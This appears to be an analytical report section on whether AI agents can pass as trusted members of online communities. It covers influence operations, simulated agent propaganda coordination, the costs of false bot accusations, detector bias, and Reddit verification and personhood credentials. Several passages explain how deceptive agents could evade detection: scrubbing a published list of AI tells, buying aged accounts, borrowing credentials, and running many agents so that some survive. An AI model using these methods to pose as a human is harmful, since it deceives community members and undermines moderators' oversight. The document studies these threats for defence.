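Most figures about these campaigns measure *reach*, meaning how many people saw or followed an account. Passing as an insider requires *acceptance*, meaning that members treat the account as one of their own. An account can have one without the other. Someone may follow a meme account for years because the memes are funny, without wondering who runs it. In the xz case, Jia Tan needed only the trust of one overworked maintainer, not a large audience.

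The Iranian accounts with 79,400 followers illustrate the difference. A Meta spokesperson called their reach "moderate" and their engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also proposed joint posts to prominent political figures and news outlets. Agreeing would have meant treating the account as a fellow activist or at least a useful ally, and nobody agreed. They may not have suspected the accounts, though, since busy politicians presumably ignore many offers from real students and graphic designers too.

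Operators can also fake reach. The Malaysian platform let operators set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. Automated comments made the main accounts in the Israeli network look popular. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) says that Reddit's new AI tools remove nearly two million fake votes a day, so upvotes are doubtful evidence that people liked a post.

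Real reach is usually small. In the data from Two Six Technologies, a typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russia accounts did much better, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post, many of them from real people. For an account with 20,000 followers, that is about one reaction per thousand followers on each post. Ordinary users also get few reactions, so these low rates don't show that readers recognized the accounts as fake. Higher rates wouldn't show whether a campaign worked, either. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

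Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads. The lowest is for content that stays in one community on one platform. This makes sense for propaganda, but an agent that fifteen boat restorers had come to regard as a friend would get the lowest rating. A campaign's low rating is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can become insiders.

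Acceptance would leave different traces, such as members asking the account for advice, remembering what it told them, inviting it to a private chat or defending it when someone called it a bot. Meta reports that another Iranian network posted in activists' Facebook groups in Africa under invented identities such as nurses and women's rights advocates. Such groups are a good place to look for these traces, though the network is known to have used AI mostly to make graphics. The published figures include the number of followers but not how the activists treated the accounts.

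### The swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the danger will come from many agents working together. They write that agents with lasting identities could embed themselves in communities and make an opinion look like the members' own consensus. Olejnik, who builds simulations of such campaigns, describes the paper's subject in the same way.

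Parts of this have already happened. Single operators control hundreds or thousands of accounts and use models to write their posts, and at least one operation has given its agents lasting memory. If the American officials are right, agents have also opened accounts and coordinated messages with little human help.

Most of the evidence that agents can organise a campaign by themselves comes from simulation. In a University of Southern California study, researchers gave agents a shared goal and let them work out how to pursue it. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agents copied whatever worked for their teammates and repeated one another's content with slight changes. Agents may need only to know which accounts share their goal to start acting together. In the most elaborate version, where the agents made decisions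 collectively, they arrived at five strategies that real propagandists also use, including promoting one another's posts and concentrating on receptive audiences, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The claim that agents will embed themselves in communities is still a forecast. Simulations in which agents agree on a plan don't show that a forum's regulars would befriend them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe content that feels authentic and avoids detection. Such promotional claims are also weak evidence, because a company selling influence has an incentive to make them.

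However, an operator is more likely to keep some agents in a community by running many of them. Suppose each agent has a 3% chance per week of doing something that exposes it (an invented figure). It then has about a one in five chance of lasting a year. An operator who runs fifty such agents can expect about ten to survive the year, while members who have caught the other forty may believe they are good at catching bots.

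This assumes that the agents' risks are independent. But agents have to support one another to fake a consensus, and that support could link them, as it linked the sockpuppets that Kumar and colleagues studied. Catching one agent could then expose many. The weekly risk would probably also change over time. Members ask an account fewer questions once they are used to it, but the account also builds up more past statements that it could contradict.

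### What a record of lasting membership would look like

Convincing evidence that an agent can keep up membership would require an account that a model had verifiably run for at least several months, with logs showing how much humans had helped it. The account would need to have joined as a stranger and talked repeatedly with the same regulars. Before learning that a model ran it, those regulars would need to have said which recent arrivals they considered members, because afterwards they might misremember whether they had doubts.

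The record would also need to include human newcomers who joined at about the same time. Many people post for a few weeks and leave no impression, so an agent that nobody remembers after six months may have done no worse than they did. The record would have to include every agent that started, too, because a single success chosen from fifty attempts would be little evidence of how often agents succeed.

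No published case comes close to showing an agent keeping up membership over time. The Zurich accounts lasted for months but rarely returned to a thread, and the activist's impersonator began with the activist's own contacts. Two Six Technologies explicitly excludes "deep cover" accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, and these are the accounts most likely to have settled into a community.

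Most people who could document an agent's long-term membership in a community have reasons not to. A propagandist whose agent had become a trusted regular would want to keep using it. 404 Media reported in 2025 that the company Massive Blue sells AI personas to American police forces. A force whose persona had been accepted by a group of suspects would also be unlikely to reveal it during the investigation.

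Researchers could keep proper logs, but after the outcry over the Zurich experiment, few universities are likely to approve months of deception. Asking members for consent makes the study acceptable but also warns them, and they may then question newcomers more than usual. A forum could agree a year ahead that some unspecified newcomers might be agents, and most members might have stopped thinking about it by the time the agents arrived. The result would still slightly understate how well agents do where nobody expects them.

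## How often real members are wrongly accused

A forum that knows agents may have joined will look for them and will accuse some real members. When agents are rare, these false accusations can easily outnumber the correct ones, even if members are good at telling agents from people.

Suppose 200 of a forum's 10,000 posters are AI agents. A reader judges every poster, catching 80% of the agents and wrongly flagging 5% of the humans (all figures are invented). The reader correctly accuses 160 agents (80% of 200) but wrongly accuses 490 humans (5% of 9,800), so only about one in four accusations is right.

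In general, if *a* is the share of posters who are agents, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are right is

*ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The table keeps the same reader and changes the number of agents.

| Agents among 10,000 posters | Agents caught | Humans accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
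| 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

Agents have to make up about 6% of posters before half of this reader's accusations are right. Members also can't easily tell how many agents their community has, because going from 20 agents to 200 raises the number of accusations only from 515 to 650.

Nobody has a good figure for the share of agents on real forums. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites an estimate that AI generates about 5% of the content on Reddit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* puts the extra share of machine-written posts in information-seeking communities below 5.1%, although the margin of error extends above that. Both figures measure text rather than agents, and some of that text comes from real members who use chatbots.

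The false-alarm rate of 5% may be too low for human readers. On r/RealOrAI, where members vote on whether images and videos are AI-generated, Elmas could compare 285 verdicts with the right answers. Members caught 95 of 119 AI posts (80%) but also called 55 of 166 real posts AI (33%). The odds of that mistake rose by about 16% a month. If readers of a forum with 200 agents had the same error rates, about one in 21 accusations would be right. However, members of r/RealOrAI are looking for fakes and may be more suspicious than people reading an ordinary thread.

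A detector with very few false alarms would produce a very different result. At the rates Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon on long texts, a forum with 200 agents and similarly long posts could expect about 195 accusations, all but one of them correct.

### Who gets accused

Gilbert studies online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts write long answers to questions about history. She reports that its members increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. People rarely accuse the bots that are on the subreddit, but often accuse real experts, including a famous historian who was a longtime participant. The moderators delete all public accusations, but they have themselves banned real people, and some members have withdrawn after a false accusation.

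This is one moderator's testimony, without counts. Moderators may remove most bots before members can accuse them, which would make members' judgement look less accurate than it is. The subreddit also requires thorough answers, and many readers presumably expect thorough, carefully organised answers from a chatbot.

Experts may also attract accusations because more people read them. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that someone was more likely to suspect AI when a work got more exposure. If one reader in a thousand wrongly accuses a post's writer, a post with 100 readers has about a 10% chance of drawing an accusation, and one with 2,000 readers has about an 86% chance. A forum's most popular members could therefore face regular accusations even if hardly anybody doubts them.

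Data from Twitter fit this explanation. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, examined more than a million checks that people ran between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a public tool that scores how automated an account looks. The typical checked account was almost four years old, compared with two years for Twitter accounts in general, and had nearly four times as many followers. Only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or more out of 1, which people usually read as a bot, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less, which suggests a human. The tool also makes mistakes, and some people may have checked accounts out of curiosity.

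Those checks were private. In public, people may call someone a bot without believing it. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected about nine million accusations that Twitter users made between 2007 and 2022. Up to 2016, accusers used "bot" much as they used "software" and "script". From 2017 they used it more like "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and the accused accounts scored as far more human than before. Accusations increasingly came up in arguments about elections or vaccines, often between people on opposite political sides. Moderators who treat every such accusation as a report of a suspected bot will mostly be investigating arguments between users.

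Gilbert also writes that people with disabilities and English learners, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, are often accused. Neither Twitter study measured this. The closest experiment is *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024), which showed Americans press releases attributed to invented freelancers and told them that the freelancers might have used AI. People wrote all the texts, but the researchers made half of them wordier to arouse suspicion. They also varied the freelancers' names and photographs.

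| Comparison | Share who thought AI wrote the text |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| East Asian / white American | 42.0% / 35.1% |
| Black / white | 37.2% / 40.2% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant. The difference between East Asian and white freelancers was no longer significant after controlling for writing style, and the difference between Black and white freelancers could easily have been due to chance. So the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a foreign name alone arouses suspicion. It did not test whether the way learners write arouses suspicion.

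Some evidence suggests that certain groups are falsely accused more often at school. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The same paper describes an autistic professor and an autistic student who were falsely accused and thought their way of writing was the reason. The old detector used in the study flagged writers who were probably autistic only slightly more often than others. That difference is too small to explain many accusations, but human readers may be more biased.

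### Detectors and second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias against English learners comes from tests of detection software. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, but almost none of the American students'. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 Chinese students' essays.

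Liang's explanation was that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Learners with a small vocabulary choose common words, which are easy for a language model to predict. But learners also make mistakes, which are hard to predict. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that in Czech, which has complicated word endings, the mistakes had a larger effect than the common words, making learners' essays less predictable than native speakers'. Their three detectors had no systematic bias against learners. One flagged 8.7% of learners' essays and 6.2% of native speakers', a difference that could be due to chance.

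Even so, detectors may still be unfair to people learning English. When Al Ali and colleagues measured Liang's English essays with a newer model, the learners' writing was still the more predictable. Results also still vary between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One flagged practically none of the manuscripts, and another flagged all of them.

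Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had edited. Editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. A learner who asks a friend to correct a post could therefore look more or less like a machine, depending on the detector. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether learners fared worse than native speakers.

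A forum can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on posts from before late 2022, nearly all of which were written by humans. If the detector flags 5% of them, its false-alarm rate on that forum's writing is about 5%. Moderators who know which members are language learners could also compare their rate with that of native speakers. People's writing may have changed since then, but this estimate is still much better than a developer's figure for other kinds of text.

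### Calling a real member an informer

Activist groups faced a similar problem long before AI, and the FBI deliberately made it worse. From 1956 to 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt American political groups. According to the US Senate Select Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), all five programmes used the "snitch jacket", the tactic of making a genuine member look like an informer. Agents sent anonymous letters, forged informers' reports and had real informers start rumours.

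One target in San Diego advised people about the military draft. By coincidence, he had been present when federal agents arrested one man for a draft offence, and had been at the place where another man was staying shortly before that man was arrested. A real informer remarked at a meeting that this was strange. The members trusted the informer, and the FBI's local office reported that the group then "completely ostracized" the adviser.

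The FBI also tried to spread suspicion without naming anyone. It told fourteen field offices to interview people linked to the Revolutionary Union at the same time, so that those interviewed would think informers had reached the group's highest levels. An FBI office in Philadelphia planned to make a Communist Party member look like an informer. If the plan had worked, the party would have expelled him on false evidence, although he really was an infiltrator working for a private anti-Communist group.

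It is hard to tell how often these methods worked. Field offices reported results for only 22% of all approved COINTELPRO actions, and they had instructions to claim credit when in doubt. The snitch jacket did put people in danger, however, because the FBI used it in groups known to have murdered informers. Being called a bot is rarely that dangerous. But making an accusation online takes almost no effort, so someone who wanted to damage a forum could accuse its regulars of being AI without getting a single agent accepted.

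### Suspicion without an impostor

When the FBI's methods worked, it was because members couldn't easily check whether an accusation was true. An innocent member could deny being an informer, but a real informer would deny it too. Members who can't tell the difference may become guarded with everyone, and the group then loses some of its trust even if it has no impostor.

AI could have the same effect. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for people who support others through mental health problems online, calls this "authorship spillover". Participants expected that once people knew such tools existed, they would doubt comments that humans had written without help. One worried that people seeking support would wonder whether anyone had read their posts. These were predictions rather than measurements of trust.

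Suspicion can also hurt someone's income. In the freelancer experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, participants rated their willingness to hire at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI and around 40 when they strongly suspected it. Part of that gap may exist because participants suspected AI when they disliked the writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who called two books AI-generated even though neither could contain text from a language model, apparently because they found the writing generic. In the Chinese art communities studied in *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), arguments over suspected AI sometimes turned into personal attacks, and accused artists offered surprisingly often to prove themselves by drawing live.

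A community can't avoid these harms by ignoring agents. If members know that nobody is looking for machines, they have even more reason to doubt one another. Gilbert argues that unchecked AI content also crowds out expert answers. A good answer about history takes time to write, Reddit's voting system rewards whatever appears first, and a chatbot can answer within seconds. In her view, moderation lets readers trust the content that remains.

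### Weighing the two errors

How sure moderators should be before they ban an account depends on what each mistake costs. If *b* is the harm of banning a real member and *l* the harm of leaving an agent in place, a ban does more good than harm only when the chance that the account is an agent exceeds

*b* / (*b* + *l*).

On the invented boat restorers' forum, a member's standing was worth 60 hours of work, and an impostor who got in did 20 hours of damage. If a wrongly banned member loses those 60 hours, moderators should be at least 75% sure before banning someone. An accusation with a one in four chance of being right falls far short of that, but it may still justify a private question, which a real member can answer in a few minutes.

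A second reader could help a lot in theory. If one with the same error rates independently judged the 650 accused posters, both readers would accuse 128 agents and about 25 humans. About 84% of their joint accusations would be right, which is enough for the boat forum to ban someone, but 72 of the 200 agents would not be accused by both.

Agreement among real accusers seems to be weaker evidence than agreement among people who judge independently. Elmas found that 28% of Twitter accounts checked by five or more people on the same day scored as bots, compared with 16.5% of all checked accounts. Assenmacher and colleagues found almost no relation after 2016 between an account's bot score and the number of people who had publicly accused it. People who pile on in an argument are not judging independently. Moderators would learn more by asking several members separately, before any of them has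 seen an accusation.

The harm from mistakes also differs between communities. A forum where members lend one another money might accept more wrongful bans than a support group, where a false accusation could drive away someone in crisis. AskHistorians can avoid part of the problem by removing any answer that isn't thorough, whoever wrote it. Judging replies by quality wouldn't be enough for a support group, because its members may value a kind and sensible reply much less if no person has read their post.

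## Whether checks on accounts can replace reading for cues

A support group that wants a person behind every reply often can't tell from the text whether a person wrote it, so it may want to check the account. Most of the checks that platforms have introduced show at best that an account has a human owner. That owner may let an agent write the posts, and even an owner who writes every word may be an impostor.

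### What volunteer moderators do

Moderators have mostly relied on reading for cues. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) reports interviews from the summer of 2023 with fifteen volunteer moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI content. Twelve looked for telltale patterns in the text, six looked at the account's history, four looked for breaks with the community's usual style, and four looked for factual errors. A moderator of r/museum, for example, would wonder about a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of.

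A moderator of r/ChangeMyView said that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's replies to other people. This difference can expose a member who pastes in a chatbot's answer. It is much less useful for detecting an agent, because the same model writes everything the agent posts.

The researchers recorded both r/ChangeMyView moderators' concern about AI as low, and one of the two said trolls were easy to spot on the forum. A little over a year later, the Zurich accounts began posting there, and the moderators learned that the accounts were AI only when the Zurich researchers wrote to them. Most of the fifteen moderators were confident in their methods, but nobody has measured how often any of them were right.

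Checking a post also takes longer than making one, because someone can paste in a chatbot's answer in seconds but a moderator has to read all of it. At five minutes a post, a hundred suspicious posts a day would take one volunteer more than eight hours. Six of the moderators copied posts into detection software, but one found that it flagged every poem. Because a false accusation can drive a member away, a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said the team might watch an account for a while before acting.

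Rules reduce some of this work. Seven moderators thought people posted less AI content once a rule told them not to, though another pointed out that bots don't read rules. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) found that only 1.2% of subreddits had a rule about AI in November 2024, more than twice as many as in July 2023. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the figure was 17%. Support groups were less likely than others to have one, even though their members may care most about who is writing.

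### A public list of signs

Lloyd and colleagues left the moderators' specific signs out of their paper so as not to help people avoid them. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, by contrast, publish a list of features they have noticed in machine-written text, *Signs of AI writing*. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, the editors advise looking for a combination of signs, because human writing sometimes has them too. Most of the signs are not enough to justify "speedy deletion", which removes a page without the usual discussion.

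The Wikipedia volunteers' list of AI tells helps both moderators and impostors. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* reports that a developer turned it into instructions for a chatbot to avoid the listed patterns.

A published list of signs of AI writing still catches careless users of AI, but it becomes worse at clearing anyone once other users learn to remove the signs. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of AI texts and 2% of human ones (invented figures). Finding it multiplies the odds that an AI wrote the text by 30. If half of the people who use AI then learn to remove the sign, it appears in 30% of AI texts, and finding it still multiplies the odds by 15. The absence of the sign used to cut the odds to about 41% of their earlier value, but now it cuts them only to about 71%.

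Publishing the signs moderators look for also lets an accused writer see the supposed evidence and argue with it. Moderators who keep the signs secret have to ask members to trust them.

A list of this kind suits Wikipedia because its rule applies to the text, whether an agent or a veteran editor submitted it. Since March 2026, the English edition has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions such as copyediting one's own writing. Such a list is much less useful to a forum that wants to know who its members are.

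### Reddit asks for a human

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to show that a human was behind them. Signs of automation, such as posting very fast, trigger the request. Huffman said most users would never see it. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit may restrict an account that doesn't pass. Bots that follow the rules, such as those that help moderators, get an "App" label instead.

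The first checks used a *passkey*, a login key stored on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit's assessment that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". It doesn't show that different accounts have different owners. Reddit was also considering services that use biometrics to show someone is a unique person. It accepts government identity documents, checked by an outside company, only where the law requires them, and calls this the least private option.

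Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed verification, since each had a researcher behind it. This seems right for passkeys, because one researcher could have unlocked a phone for all 34 accounts. Reddit also requires verification only from accounts it suspects. But it removed about twenty of the Zurich accounts without this check, so verification is not its only defence.

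There is little evidence of what the checks have achieved. According to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (July 2026), Reddit's updated systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. Reddit also removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, but PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) notes that it was already doing so before the announcement. These figures don't show how many accounts Reddit asked to verify, how many failed, or how many of the failed accounts belonged to real people.

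Even a weak check can be worth making if it costs real members little. On the boat restorers' forum, where a missed agent did 20 hours of damage, suppose that a passkey request takes a real member six minutes, or 0.1 hours, and stops one agent in ten. The request does more good than harm once the chance that an account is an agent exceeds

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × 20) ≈ 5%.

Moderators had to be 75% sure an account was an agent before banning it, so they could send this request far more freely than they could ban. But they should learn very little when an account passes. An account with a 25% chance of being an agent before the request would still have a 23% chance after passing.

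The calculation assumes that real members can pass the checks, but many Reddit users worried that they might not. One described losing her Instagram account after the company mistook her for a bot. She sent videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Reddit's volunteer moderators can hear appeals. Gilbert says AskHistorians allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal.

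PPC Land also reports that Reddit will use comments calling an account a bot as one of its signals. This is risky because people could make such comments to force an opponent to go through verification. On Twitter, bot accusations often came out of political arguments.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a stronger kind of proof. A later design study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), quotes their definition: a digital credential with which users can show that they are real people, "without disclosing any personal information". It involves a user, an issuer who confirms that the user is a person, and a site that wants proof. A typical design works like this:

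1. The user goes to an issuer, such as a government office or a company, and shows that they are a real person who has not enrolled before. World ID, a commercial service, does this by scanning the user's iris.
2. The user's phone creates a secret number, *k*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When a site with the name *s* asks for proof, the phone computes a tag, *t* = *F*(*k*, *s*). The function *F* is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from *t* to *k*.
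4. The phone sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical demonstration that the tag comes from a certified number, and it reveals nothing about which one.

A person always produces the same tag on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The person's tag is different on each site, so sites can't match accounts by comparing tags. The issuer knows who enrolled but not where they use the credential.

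This would seriously hinder someone who wants to run fifty agents on one forum, because each agent would need a different person's credential. However, people can lend or sell theirs. An account on the boat forum brought an impostor a net gain of 58 hours, so an operator could pay a credential's owner up to the value of those hours without losing out. If members' own checks stop half of all impostors, that maximum falls to the value of 27 hours. Whether the credential deters an operator therefore depends on whether it sells for more than the access is worth.

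Credentials also make bans more severe, because a wrongly banned member with only one credential can't open a new account and start again, as they can today. If permanent exclusion makes a real member lose 180 hours instead of 60, moderators should be 90% sure before banning someone, rather than 75%.

World ID is the best-known service of this type. Huffman said the internet needs this kind of verification, but Reddit was still considering it when it announced the checks.

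### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

Many people dislike the idea of proving that they are human to talk. In a podcast interview (Bateman and Pickles, 2026), host Jon Bateman asked whether people would have to prove their identities online at the expense of privacy and democracy. His guest, Nick Pickles, is policy chief at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. Sam Altman co-founded that company and also runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote their proposal. These ties are a reason to ask who would profit from such a system, though Adler and Hitzig's co-authors came from many other organisations.

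The usual reply to the privacy objection is that the site learns only the tag. This answers the concern about the site, but users still have to trust the issuer, and they cannot replace a stolen iris scan as they could a password. A credential also does not hide other traces people leave, such as a writing style that a model can recognise.

Some people could not get a credential because they lack a suitable phone or identity documents, or live far from any issuer. A site can include more of them by accepting several issuers. But each issuer can certify the same person once, so a site that accepts five issuers lets one person open up to five accounts. Someone running fifty agents would then need the credentials of ten people instead of fifty.

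The loss of anonymity is harder to fix. A strict limit of one account per person would stop real members from opening a second account for private matters. A site could instead let each phone produce three unrelated tags, for example by adding 1, 2 or 3 to the calculation, so that the site could not tell that the three accounts belonged together. But someone it banned could then come back twice, and 17 people would be enough to give fifty agents accounts.

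Any setting that helps honest members also helps operators, so the choice depends on the community. A marketplace could reasonably insist on one account per person, but a support group that did the same might lose the people who need it most. After Huffman's announcement, several users said they would leave Reddit if it made identity checks mandatory, however well it protected their data.

### Waiting, vouching and meeting

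Communities also have older ways of screening newcomers. The simplest is a waiting period, and many forums refuse posts from new accounts. In November 2026, Novaknown found accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents each, compared with 9 cents for a new one. A buyer could therefore get an account that was four years old for less than 50 cents extra. Even if only one in ten worked, as with the accounts that the Israeli company IntelEye bought, each working account would cost about $5.60.

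A better check is how long someone has taken part in the forum itself, since a bought account rarely has a history there. But waiting takes an agent almost no effort, so the check mainly gives regulars time to notice something wrong, which helps only if they are looking.

When a forum requires invitations, an existing member has to answer for each newcomer. If the forum records who invited whom, it can trace a caught agent to the member who let it in and to everyone else that member invited. But an agent that gets in can invite others. If each member has five invitations, one agent could bring in five more, and those could bring in another 25. Like vouching among criminals, invitations work best when the sponsor already knows the newcomer, so they keep out people who don't know any members yet, such as someone who has just bought a first boat.

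Lloyd and colleagues mention having an existing member interview newcomers, though mainly to teach them the rules. They warn that interviews take time and may deter people. Judging by the Finnish imitation games, a text interview would probably not stop a current model. A voice call may be harder to fake, at least with the voice systems of 2024 and 2025.

The paper also describes proofs invented by anonymous communities before language models existed. One was a photograph of the poster holding a piece of paper with the current date and time. Another was an arrangement of complex symbols that meant something only to the group, a typed shibboleth. Both worked because they took effort or knowledge to produce. Both are presumably less reliable now, because image generators have made the photograph easier to fake and a program can copy the symbols from any post that contains them.

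Meeting in person is the strongest of these checks. It shows that a human exists, and a few hours in a boatyard will show whether that person knows anything about boats without a chatbot's help. But undercover police officers spent years among the activists they were spying on, so a meeting does not rule out a human impostor. Requiring a meeting also excludes members who live far away, can't travel or have good reason to hide who they are.

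### A verified human can still let an agent post

An account's owner can pass any of these checks and still hand the account to an agent the next day. The table shows what each check can establish about an account.

| Check | Has a human owner | Human writes the posts | Belongs to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI signs | No | Evidence against, if signs appear | No |
| Passkey | Probably | No | No |
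| Personhood credential | Yes, unless lent or stolen | No | No |
| Waiting period | No | No | Very weak evidence |
| Invitation from someone who knows the newcomer | Good evidence | No | Good evidence |
| Meeting in person | Yes | No | Depends on what members ask |

Reddit deliberately left open the question of who writes the posts. Huffman described AI-assisted writing as an annoying but lasting part of how people communicate, and the site lets each community set its own rules about it.

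To find out who wrote a post, a site would have to observe it being written. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that platforms could show how long someone spent editing a post, but they acknowledge that this intrudes on users' privacy. Editing time also would not prove that a person composed the post, since they could slowly type out what a chatbot wrote.

Some communities can tolerate this gap. If a known boat restorer lets an agent answer questions about varnish and the advice ruins somebody's deck, the members know whom to blame and can question or expel him. The credential keeps him from simply returning under another name. But members of a support group would take little comfort in knowing that a verified human had sent them an automated message of sympathy.

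The same gap appears in reverse on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where humans have posed as agents. The site could give newcomers a task that a program can finish in a second and a person cannot, but passing would show only that a program was involved at that moment. A human could use a program to pass the test, then post their own words through the account. An agent's owner can also tell it what to write, which makes it unclear whether the post is the agent's or the human's.

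This matters for research that treats Moltbook posts as the work of agents, such as the comparison of gossip on Moltbook and PTT. If people wrote some of those posts and gossiped at the human rate, the agents gossiped even less than reported.
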